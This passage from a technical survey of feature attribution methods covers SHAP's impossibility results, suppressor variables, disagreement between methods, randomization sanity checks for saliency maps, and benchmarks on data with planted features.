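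A model with one variable is enough to show the idea. Let the input be $t = 1$ and the baseline $t = 0$. Completeness fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0)$, whatever the model does elsewhere. Now take three models that behave differently between 0.8 and 1.2:

- one rises, with $f(t) = t - 1$;
- one falls, with $f(t) = 1 - t$;
- one is flat, with $f(t) = 0$.

To the left of 0.8, each model continues as a straight line that reaches 0 at $t = 0$. All three have $f(1) = f(0) = 0$, so the feature's score is 0 in each. If the lines reached −5 at $t = 0$ instead, the score would be 5 in each, and the behaviour near the input would not change. Any score is therefore compatible with any local behaviour. The argument extends to many features because a model can be a sum of one-variable functions, and linearity then makes each feature's score depend only on that feature's function.

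The proof requires some of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood the user cares about, so that the model's slope can change in between. It also requires the set of possible models to include functions that behave as chosen near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere.

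"Random guessing" has a precise meaning here. Suppose the user must decide whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Sensitivity is the user's lowest chance of answering "rises" across all the models that rise, and specificity is the lowest chance of answering "falls" across all those that fall. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A user who ignores the model and tosses a coin gets a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5. One who always answers "rises" gets a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. In the worst case, a user who has the attribution scores and wants a sensitivity of 0.9 still can't have a specificity above 0.1. This doesn't show that the scores are useless for a typical network.

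Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. For models of the form $f(t) = at^n - t$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they found that the score and the slope at $t = 1$ have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. For example, if $a = 1$, $n = 2$ and the baseline is equally likely to be −0.8 or 0.8, the score is −0.64 although the output is rising. Their proof assumes that the baseline values average zero, but their stated result omits this assumption. It matters because with a single baseline at 0.8, the signs would differ only about 2% of the time, since a baseline close to the input gives a better estimate of the slope there.

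Their experiments are better evidence about real networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the scores with the effect of moving a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets. The image results seem less damaging because each feature was a single pixel, and few people use a heatmap to predict the effect of changing one pixel.

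### Questions the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers two common uses of attributions. A rejected loan applicant may use them to decide whether to raise or lower some quantity, and an auditor may use them to check whether a model responds to a watermark on an X-ray. A positive score doesn't show that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't show that the feature has no effect on the output.

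A complete method can still be used to compare the output with its value at the baseline. In the one-variable example, the score is exactly how far the output would fall if the feature moved to its baseline value. For very small changes, the gradient is reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features, but haven't proved one. Their argument also requires features with more than a few possible values, so it doesn't directly apply to a word that is either present or absent. The theorem doesn't cover contextual decomposition because its separate scores needn't add up to the output, but this isn't evidence that contextual decomposition does better.

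One remedy is to decide on the exact question and then run the model many times. To check whether a model responds to ten pixels, the user tries random values for those pixels and sees whether the output changes by more than a chosen amount. The test never gives a false alarm for a model that ignores the pixels. In one example, about 20,000 runs give a better than 90% chance of catching a model whose output changes by more than 1% when the pixels change by 5%. The guarantee requires a known limit on how quickly the output can change as the pixels change, because otherwise the samples could miss a narrow spike. The number of runs also grows exponentially with the number of features, so the test is practical for a watermark but not for a whole image.

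SHAP could still be informative for trained networks if they are simpler than the models in the proof. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) supports the general form of this defense, since it concludes that local explanations become informative only under an assumption that the model is simple or the explanation is locally stable. The defense requires showing that the assumption holds for the network in question, and the experiments above suggest that ordinary training isn't enough to ensure that it does.

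SHAP and integrated gradients have both of the properties in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, and these properties cause the problem. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe the theorem as proof that no method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once, and they infer that disagreement between methods is unavoidable.

### Suppressor variables

A faithful score can mislead people about the world even when the model relies on no shortcut. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a simple example ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). The target $y$ equals a signal $z$, which is either 1 or −1. One measurement contains the signal plus some interference, $x_1 = z + d$. Another contains only the interference, $x_2 = d$. The best model subtracts one from the other:

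$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = (z + d) - d = z.$$

This model is always right. If $z = 1$ and $d = 3$, the inputs are 4 and 3, and SHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all give scores of $+4$ and $-3$. The score of $x_2$ is three times the size of the prediction, even though $x_2$ is independent of $y$. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable.

Suppressors occur in ordinary data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024; revised April 2026) describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model may use age to correct the reading. A doctor who saw a high score for age could easily conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease.

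Wilming and colleagues worked out the scores for a more general version of the example, with correlated noise. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations and both common versions of SHAP all gave the suppressor a nonzero score. Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't solve this, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. The few methods that gave the suppressor exactly zero all used the correlations in the training data. One of them, the "pattern" method, scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example above, the output is $z$, which has no covariance with $d$.

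Some of the usual safeguards don't help. The weights of a linear regression have the same problem, so a simpler model isn't necessarily easier to interpret. Deleting $x_2$ makes the predictions worse, so a deletion test would support its high score. A randomization test, which checks that scrambling the model's weights changes the scores, would also miss the problem, because these scores do depend on the weights. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) therefore bases a benchmark on suppressors.

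Saying that the model uses $x_2$ is true of edits to the input but misleading about changes in the world. If an engineer edits $x_2$ from 3 to 2 and leaves $x_1$ alone, the output changes from 1 to 2. A score of zero would omit this effect, which is a natural objection to it if an attribution should describe the model. But if the interference itself falls from 3 to 2, both measurements fall and the output stays at 1.

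Haufe and colleagues accept part of this reply. They agree that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs a list of the features the model uses, but argue that most other purposes require more. An auditor who finds a high score for sex in a hiring model can't tell from the score whether the model favours one sex or uses sex to remove an irrelevant sex difference from another measurement. They propose that a method should assign importance to a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the target, and call this the statistical association property. They argue that methods without it can't be relied on for model diagnosis, scientific discovery or choosing interventions.

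This requirement is too strict for features that matter only in combination. Suppose a disease occurs when a patient has exactly one of two gene variants, and each variant is independently present in half the population. Each variant alone is independent of the disease, but the pair determines it. A method that meets the requirement would have to score both variants at zero, although interactions between genes are among the discoveries Haufe and colleagues hope for. Wilming and colleagues studied a linear problem and say that nonlinear cases still need clear definitions of importance. The requirement makes more sense if it applies to groups of features as well as single ones, although the pair $(x_1, x_2)$ in the suppressor example could then be scored as important without any indication of which feature carries the signal.

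Correlated features cause another difficulty when several models fit the data equally well. If two features are nearly interchangeable, one accurate model may rely mostly on the first and another mostly on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then reverse between them, so it can't also be stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Software has verified the logic of the four-line core proof, but whether equally good models actually rank the features differently has to be established for each problem.

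### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often six methods gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered such conflicts at work. Most of them cared about the top features, their order and their signs rather than the exact scores, so the paper measures agreement on those properties.

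The results vary enormously with the data:

- For a network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants.
- For an LSTM that sorted news by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in the same position.
- For photographs divided into large regions, LIME and a sampling version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order.
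- For single pixels in the same photographs, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001, or essentially none.

Sarpong and Commey report a median rank correlation below 0.5 from this study. The paper's main text does not contain that figure, and a single median would not show the difference between 0.90 and 0.001.

Some measures of agreement can also be high by chance. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features for the defendants, but two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average.

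The study's evidence on how people settle these conflicts is worrying but limited. Of the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work, 12 (86%) described using arbitrary rules of thumb or no method at all. When participants chose between two conflicting attributions in the study, 32% of their reasons were that one matched their intuition better, a criterion that favours plausibility over faithfulness.

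Agreement between attribution methods doesn't show that their scores are correct. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods built on the usual axioms tend to give similar scores, so they may share a flaw. In the suppressor example, SHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients all gave $x_2$ a score of −3. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that attribution methods agree more about them. This may be convenient for users, but it changes the model, and the scores the methods agree on could still be wrong.

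Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a good explanation for much of the disagreement. They show that eight popular methods, including LIME, SHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients, all approximate the model with a simpler function. The methods differ in the neighbourhood of inputs they use and in how they measure the error. For example, the gradient and integrated gradients disagree about the curve $1 - e^{-5x}$ because the gradient uses only the nearly flat part around $x = 1$, while integrated gradients uses the whole range from 0 to 1. Han and colleagues also prove that no method can be best for every neighbourhood. Users therefore have to decide which changes to the input they care about before asking which method is most faithful.

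### Five choices behind an attribution

Sarpong and Commey trace many of these conflicts to five choices built into a method and often not disclosed to the user. Small examples show how much each choice can matter.

| Choice | What it decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What a feature's absence means | If $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ and the model is $f = x_1$, SHAP gives $x_2$ either none of the credit or half |
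| Reference | What to compare the input with | For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, integrated gradients gives $(½, ½)$ from $(0,0)$ but $(0, 1)$ from $(1,0)$ |
| Path | How to get from the reference to the input | For $x_1x_2$ from $(0,0)$, changing $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives $(0, 1)$ instead of $(½, ½)$ |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered copies of the input to try | For $1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, LIME finds a steeper slope if its copies extend towards 0 |
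| Conservation rule | What each layer passes back, and how it divides it | In the ReLU unit with output 1.3, relevance propagation gives 2 and −1 if the bias keeps a share, or 2.6 and −1.3 if it doesn't |

The value function needs particular care because two versions of it are both called SHAP. The marginal version fills in a missing feature without regard to the remaining features. In the table's example, it gives $x_2$ no credit, which is correct for a model that doesn't use $x_2$, but it runs the model on inputs such as $(1, 0)$ that never occur in the data. The conditional version fills in a missing feature with values consistent with the remaining features. This avoids those inputs but credits $x_2$ because $x_1$ can be inferred from it. Someone auditing the model would usually want the marginal version, as long as the model gives sensible outputs on the unfamiliar inputs.

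In a preprint survey, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such assumptions along with heatmaps and rankings. Readers could then see whether two conflicting attributions measure the same thing. Interpreting the −3 in the suppressor example would also require knowing how $x_2$ relates to $x_1$ and $y$ in the data.

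## Randomizing the model or its training labels

Attribution methods can disagree for good reasons, because they measure different things. But a method has failed if it returns much the same heatmap whatever the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests for this failure. One replaces the model's weights with random numbers, and the other trains the model on shuffled labels. A heatmap that stays the same after either change can't depend on what that change destroyed.

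### Scrambling the weights

The weight test starts from a trained network and an image.

1. Compute the attribution.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the attribution for the same image again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, keeping the layers above it random, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new attribution is to the original.

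Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomization. They also randomized single layers while keeping the others as trained, to find which layers an attribution depends on. They tested Inception v3, a large network that recognises objects in photographs, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They randomized Inception v3 in 17 stages.

They measured similarity in four ways:

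- The Spearman rank correlation compares the order of the pixels in two heatmaps, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.
- A second version of the rank correlation uses absolute values, so a score of −3 counts the same as +3.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the average level, the contrast and the pattern of two pictures, patch by patch.
- A histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) records the directions of the edges in each part of a picture. The measure is the correlation between the histograms of two heatmaps.

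To see what a low value looks like, Adebayo and colleagues compared random noise with gradient maps of 50 photographs. All four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their heatmaps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map pixel by pixel. The heatmaps from these two methods stayed the same no matter how much of the network was randomized. For one medical X-ray, a fully random network gave a Guided Backpropagation map virtually indistinguishable from the trained network's. A developer who accidentally loaded an untrained network could not detect the mistake from such a heatmap.

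Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after many stages of randomization, and the maps still resembled the original as measured by SSIM, HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values. But the rank correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

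### Scrambling the labels

For the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data, so a picture of a zero might now have the label 7. They trained a new network of the same design on this data until it got more than 95% of its training examples right, which it could do only by memorizing them. On new images, it did no better than chance. They then computed heatmaps for the same test images from this network and from one trained on the true labels.

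The high training accuracy matters because a network that had failed to learn the shuffled labels might be little different from a random one. Both networks have learned a great deal, but only the one trained on the true labels has learned how the images relate to them, which makes the test relevant to claims about the world. If a heatmap stayed the same after someone assigned diagnoses to patients at random, we couldn't learn anything about the disease from it. The test takes more computation than the weight test because it requires training another network, and Adebayo and colleagues ran it only on the digits and the clothing.

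Gradients and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, many scores changed sign, but the shape of the digit was still obvious. Guided Backpropagation also changed but still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

That last result is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In the abstract, Adebayo and colleagues write that some methods are independent of both the model and the process that generated the data, but their Guided Backpropagation maps did change with the labels. The label test does show that someone looking at a heatmap could easily mistake a network that had only memorized random labels for one that had learned to recognize digits.

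### Heatmaps that mostly show the input

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with the heatmaps and found several strikingly similar. The closest matches were from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which had also failed the weight test. The researchers warn that a person may mistake the edges for an explanation because people expect to find the evidence for an object along its outline.

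The heatmap of an untrained network can show the edges in an image. A convolutional network slides the same small filter over the whole image. Suppose a row of pixels has the values 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, and an arbitrary filter takes −1 times each pixel plus 2 times the pixel to its right. Its outputs are 3, 3, −1, 1, 1. ReLU units turn the −1 into zero, and the network adds up the rest. Away from the ends of the row, the gradient of this total is 1 for a pixel in a flat area. For the two pixels on either side of the drop, it is 2 and −1, because the unit that compares them outputs zero. The edge therefore stands out in the gradient map. Adebayo and colleagues derive the same effect for a single layer of 3 × 3 filters.

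Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Nie, Zhang and Patel, who found that Guided Backpropagation seems to partly reconstruct the input and that, under certain conditions, random weights do not change its output.

Gradient times input copies the input more directly, as four pixels are enough to show.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
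| Gradient before randomization | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Gradient after randomization | −1 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Gradient times input before | 0 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Gradient times input after | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 |

With absolute values, the rank correlation between the last two rows is about 0.78. For the gradients alone it is 0, so all of the resemblance comes from multiplying by the input, which keeps black pixels at zero whatever the weights are. When the signs are kept, the correlation is −1, because the two white pixels have swapped signs and order. On a real image, with thousands of pixels, the sign changes would mostly cancel and leave a correlation near zero, as in the experiments.

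Whether these two methods pass depends on whether the scores keep their signs. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, report a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, who showed that the method passes the cascading test if the signs are kept. (Binder and colleagues describe the original tests as using only unsigned scores, but *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports the rank correlation both with and without signs.) Sundararajan and Taly's defense of the scores seems right, because positive and negative scores have opposite meanings, but it doesn't extend to a heatmap of absolute values, which shows the part of the attribution that randomization hardly affects.

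### Failures that depend on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a heatmap can change little after randomization because of the test images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a trained network should respond to the digit and a random one may well do so too. Similar heatmaps would then be correct for both networks and wouldn't count against the method. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that ImageNet photographs, which tend to centre on one object, cause the same problem.

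In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images researchers test it on. Yona and Greenfeld therefore define the effect of training on the heatmap as an average over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \left[ S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \right] \Pr(t \mid x).$$

Here $S(x; M)$ is the heatmap for image $x$ and model $M$. $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, $M'$ is a random network, and $\Pr(t \mid x)$ is the probability of the task given the image. The original tests include only ordinary tasks in this sum. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial ones on which a trained network should have a different heatmap from a random one:

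- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell damaged pictures from whole ones.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the digit and another learned to identify the addition, both with 99% accuracy.
- They joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a particular group of five classes. It was right about 77% of the time.

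On each of these tasks, Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different heatmaps for the trained and random networks. When a picture contained several objects, it highlighted the relevant one. Plain gradients did too, so this test gives no reason to prefer them to Guided Backpropagation.

The evidence is example heatmaps rather than similarity scores, which is a weakness because heatmaps are easy to misjudge by eye. It still seems enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the model. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) similarly argues that failing the weight test shows only that, for some combinations of method and task, the network's structure is enough to produce something that looks like an explanation. It doesn't show that the method is insensitive to the weights in general. Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran the tests on image and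 text classifiers in 2021 and found, according to Binder and colleagues, that the same method could perform very differently when the model and the task changed.

A method that fails on ordinary images can't be used to debug a network on such images, however well it works on half-deleted digits. Even if the heatmaps of the trained and random networks are both correct, the user can't tell from them whether the network has learned anything. Adebayo and colleagues accept that a heatmap that doesn't depend on the weights may still reflect the network's architecture, and that it could be useful for a task that requires only this.

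### What a scrambled network keeps

Binder and colleagues began by showing that randomizing a model's weights and blurring parts of its input give nearly opposite rankings of attribution methods. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which do poorly when the weights are randomized, were much better than gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients at finding patches whose loss lowered the prediction. Blurring isn't a perfect test either, because it produces unnatural images, but Binder and colleagues found faults in randomization that help to explain the disagreement.

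Randomizing the top of a network leaves the lower layers unchanged. If the output of the lower layers doesn't depend on a pixel, the network's output can't depend on it either, whatever the weights above, so a faithful attribution must give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of the image network VGG-16 and randomized the rest. Layer-wise relevance propagation still gave low scores to a lake and to grass, which were already less relevant at the twelfth layer.

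Skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer and add it back afterwards, preserve even more. Suppose a network computes $5x_1 + wx_2$, where the term $5x_1$ bypasses the layer that contains $w$. If randomization changes $w$ from 1 to −1, the attribution scores for the input $(1, 1)$ go from $(5, 1)$ to $(5, -1)$. They barely change because the model itself is nearly the same. Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of ResNet-34, which has many skip connections, and found that the network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones.

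Even without skip connections, strong signals from the lower layers tend to dominate. Binder and colleagues compare two groups of signals entering a unit with random weights, where every signal in one group is at least $K$ times as large as any in the other. If the groups are the same size, $K$ is 10 and the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers therefore usually stand out in the heatmap, whatever the upper layers' weights.

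These arguments show that less change isn't always worse. But the result with a fully random network still counts against Guided Backpropagation, because no trained layer remained to explain the resemblance.

### Noise and the repaired tests

A heatmap can also change too much. For two patches with means $m$ and $m'$, variances $v$ and $v'$, and covariance $c$, the SSIM is

$$\frac{k + 2mm'}{k + m^2 + m'^2} \times \frac{h + 2c}{h + v + v'},$$

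where $k$ and $h$ are small constants. If a method returned fresh random noise every time, the covariance would average zero and the right-hand fraction would be close to zero. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps with given means and no negative covariance, zero covariance gives the lowest expected SSIM. A random-number generator would therefore get an almost perfect result on a test that any useful method should find harder. The calibration by Adebayo and colleagues had already shown that two maps of pure noise have hardly any similarity on any of the four measures.

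This also casts doubt on the good results of plain gradients. In deep ReLU networks, gradients vary so erratically between inputs that they resemble noise, and Binder and colleagues point out that the test can't separate this noise from real sensitivity to the weights. They conclude that researchers should use randomization only to check whether a method's attributions respond to the weights at all, not to rank the methods whose attributions do. Several of them helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, which benefits from this conclusion, but their argument about noise holds regardless.

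In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström and colleagues (2023) propose two fixes to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT), which they develop further in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Smooth MPRT uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise on the result. Efficient MPRT randomizes all the weights and checks how much more complex the attribution becomes, without using a similarity measure.

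Complexity here means roughly how disordered the scores are. If entropy is the measure, four pixels with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have a complexity of about 1.36 bits, and four equal shares have 2 bits. A method that produced noise for the trained network would have equally complex attributions before and after randomization, so it would show no rise and its noise would not improve its result. An edge detector would show no rise either. The test also randomizes every weight, which avoids the problem of leaving the lower layers intact. Its weakness is that it assumes an attribution should be simpler for a trained network than for a random one. A network that used evidence from all over the image could have a faithful attribution that was already complex before randomization.

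### Randomization tests in 2026

Researchers still use the original weight test, and its difficulties remain. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) rewrote a trained ReLU network as the difference between two networks without negative weights, which left its predictions unchanged. They adapted three kinds of attribution to this form and named them SplitCAM, SplitGrad and SplitLRP. They randomized the last three feed-forward layers of VGG16 and measured how similar the heatmaps remained. The ranges below cover different settings of each method, and a lower number means the heatmaps changed more.

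| Method | HOG | Spearman, with signs | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Gradient times input | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| SplitCAM | 0.72–0.80 | 0.10–0.73 | 0.15–0.32 |
| SplitGrad | 0.68–0.80 | 0.15–0.71 | 0.09–0.31 |
| SplitLRP | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45–0.56 |

SplitLRP, which adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, looks almost completely insensitive on HOG and the rank correlation, but more sensitive than integrated gradients on SSIM. This could happen if randomization changed the size of the scores but not their pattern. If every score doubled, for example, the rank correlation would still be 1, but each fraction in the SSIM formula would fall to about 0.8 and their product to 0.64. That may not be what happened here, but it shows that a moderate SSIM doesn't have to mean that the scores depend on the weights in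 any interesting way.

Zimmermann and Loho accept that SplitLRP is insensitive. They attribute this to the non-negative weights, which make the gradients so large that changes in the last three layers hardly affect the result. They also write that SplitCAM and SplitGrad have substantially lower similarities than all the baselines, particularly in rank correlation and SSIM, but in their own results this is true only of SSIM. Gradient times input has a lower rank correlation than any version of either method, and all three standard methods in the table have much lower HOG values. They cite the test's known shortcomings but still use it to compare methods by degree of sensitivity, which Binder and colleagues advise against.

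*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) extends the reasoning behind randomization tests beyond attribution heatmaps to AI agents that analyse a dataset to answer a research question. An agent's average answer over repeated runs has to be above 50, the midpoint of the scale, which means it supports a "yes". The agent also has to behave differently on the real data than on noise. An agent that found evidence for everything would meet only the first requirement, much as a heatmap can look convincing for a network trained on shuffled labels.

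*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) proposes nine checks to run before interpreting what a model's neurons respond to. Two are null checks, which test whether the reading could have come from the arithmetic or the sampling alone. If either fails, nobody should interpret the neurons. The other seven are not pass-or-fail and only establish the limits within which the reading holds. Attribution methods would benefit from the same division, where a method would have to pass randomization tests to be considered but would get no further credit for passing.

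Passing the test deserves little credit, partly because a method can pass with completely wrong scores. Reversing the sign of every score in a gradient map leaves all four similarity measures unchanged, because the maps from the trained and random networks both change sign. The reversed method therefore passes whenever the gradient does, although it marks every pixel that raises the prediction as one that lowers it.

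The tests also compare a trained network with a randomized one, which nobody would deploy. An auditor of the pneumonia network needs to know whether it relies on the lungs or on the code printed in the corner. A method could pass the tests even if it gave the same heatmap for a network that relies on the lungs and one that relies on the code, as long as its heatmap for a randomized network looked different.

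## Testing on data where the answer is known

To test whether an attribution method can distinguish a network that relies on the lungs from one that relies on the printed code, researchers need to know already which feature each network uses. They can build data in which a feature they have chosen determines the label, train a model on it, and confirm that the model uses this planted feature. Then they check whether the attribution method finds it.

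### Confirming that the model uses the feature

A model can ignore a feature that predicts the label perfectly. This seems unlikely, so it is easy to skip confirming that the model uses the feature. Suppose a researcher stamps a watermark on every X-ray that shows cancer, and an attribution method gives the watermark a score of zero. The method may have failed, but if the tumours are easy to see, the network may have learned to recognise them instead, in which case zero is the correct score.

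In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues found a flaw in a 2020 benchmark of dog and bird pictures by Adebayo and co-authors. The background of each picture always matched the animal, and a model could classify the backgrounds alone with high accuracy, so the designers expected a correct heatmap to highlight only the background. But when Zhou and colleagues trained a model on these pictures, it was also highly accurate on the animals alone, so a heatmap that highlighted the animal could have been correct.

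Their solution is to make every other feature useless. In a task with two classes, they keep each original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then plant the feature according to the new labels. A model that ignores the planted feature has an expected accuracy of at most

$$\max(r, 1 - r).$$

With $r = 0.5$, the new labels are random, with both classes equally likely, so a model that ignores the planted feature cannot be expected to exceed 50% accuracy. A model that classifies 95% of 200 test images correctly must therefore be using that feature, since the chance of doing so well by guessing is below one in $10^{40}$.

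The absence of a feature can be informative too. If positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative ones have it along the bottom, a network can recognise a negative image by its bare top edge. Zhou and colleagues therefore count scores at either edge as correct.

Removing part of the input can also confirm which features a model uses. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) introduced BAM, a set of images with objects pasted onto scenes. A model trained to name the objects was right on 91.1% of these images, 93.1% with the scene removed, and 9.7% with only the scene. An attribution should therefore give the object more importance for this model than for one trained to name the scenes. This prediction is safe because it doesn't require an exact score for the object or the scene. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model could rely on the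 scene alone even when an object is correlated with the scene's label, so they dispute the paper's stronger claim that such an object should score highly.

*AttributionLab* (2023) uses a synthetic network as well as synthetic data, so the network's computation is known. The paper concedes that such settings may look primitive compared with real data and trained networks, but recommends them as a laboratory test for attribution methods before deployment.

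### A simulated frequency

The simulation described earlier, with independent features and one frequency that decides the label, was a test of TRIM. Singh and colleagues picked the frequency at random and labelled each example by whether that frequency was above its median. They trained a three-layer ReLU network to predict the labels and checked whether each attribution method gave that frequency the highest score. They did this for 500 simulated datasets.

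| Method, used with TRIM | Error | Equivalent number of datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.4% | 2 |
| DeepLIFT | 3.6% | 18 |
| SHAP | 4.0% | 20 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.2% | 21 |

DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity at a baseline and passes the differences back through the network. CD's lead over the other three methods is too large to be due to chance, but the differences among those three are well within the margin of error.

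The paper's main text doesn't give the accuracy of the simulated networks, which would usually confirm that they learned the rule. The results partly make up for that, because CD's only information about which frequency mattered came from the network. CD could hardly have found the right frequency in 498 datasets unless nearly all the networks had responded to it.

The task is very easy, since even the worst method was right about 96% of the time. One frequency decides everything, so the task doesn't include the interactions that CD was designed to divide. The features are independent, so there are no suppressor variables either. The test also checks only which frequency comes first, so a method could pass with scores of the wrong size. The size of each score matters for a network that estimates the density of matter from a sky map, which probably uses many frequencies at once.

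### Sentiment scores and human labels

Murdoch and colleagues originally tested CD on real reviews, for which nobody knew how the LSTM reached its predictions. So they compared CD's scores with two substitutes for the correct answer, a simpler model and labels from people. They used restaurant and business reviews from Yelp and film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), in which people have labelled individual phrases as well as whole reviews.

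For single words, they measured the correlation between each method's scores and the coefficients of a logistic regression, a linear model that adds up evidence from the words. For phrases, they looked for SST reviews containing a phrase that was one third to two thirds of the review's length and had the opposite label. One example is a sentence that praises an actress and then complains about her choices. They then measured how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones, from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation).

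| Method | Words, SST | Words, Yelp | Phrases, SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Occlusion | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

Cell decomposition, an earlier method for LSTMs, did slightly better than contextual decomposition (CD) on the words in Yelp reviews. CD's advantage is clearest on phrases, where integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of positive phrases.

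Murdoch and colleagues also tested negation. They collected short phrases such as "isn't a bad film" and computed the interaction between the negating words and the words they negate. CD's interaction scores differed clearly between negations that made a phrase positive and those that made it negative. Occlusion was the only other method tested that could produce such a score, and its scores for the two groups overlapped around zero.

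In the 2021 chapter, Singh and colleagues add a list of the phrases with the highest average scores in the SST validation set. The positive ones include "pleasurable" and "a pretty amazing accomplishment", and the negative ones include "grotesque", "sleep" and "ultimately a pointless endeavour". They present the list as a check, since every phrase has the right sentiment.

These results are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness, because the SST labels record what people think. The list of top phrases is especially weak evidence, because a dictionary of positive and negative words could produce a similar list without any model. If an actor's name had appeared on the list, nobody could have told whether CD's attribution was wrong or the LSTM had learned that reviewers like that actor's films.

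The logistic regression doesn't give the correct answer for the LSTM either. It classified 83.2% of SST reviews correctly and the LSTM 87.2%, so the two models must treat some reviews differently. Even a perfectly faithful method would therefore have a correlation below 1. Nobody knows how far below, so 0.76 isn't necessarily better than 0.72. The negation test is more informative, because an LSTM this accurate has probably learned something about negation, and a method that shows no trace of it has probably missed it.

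### Planted words

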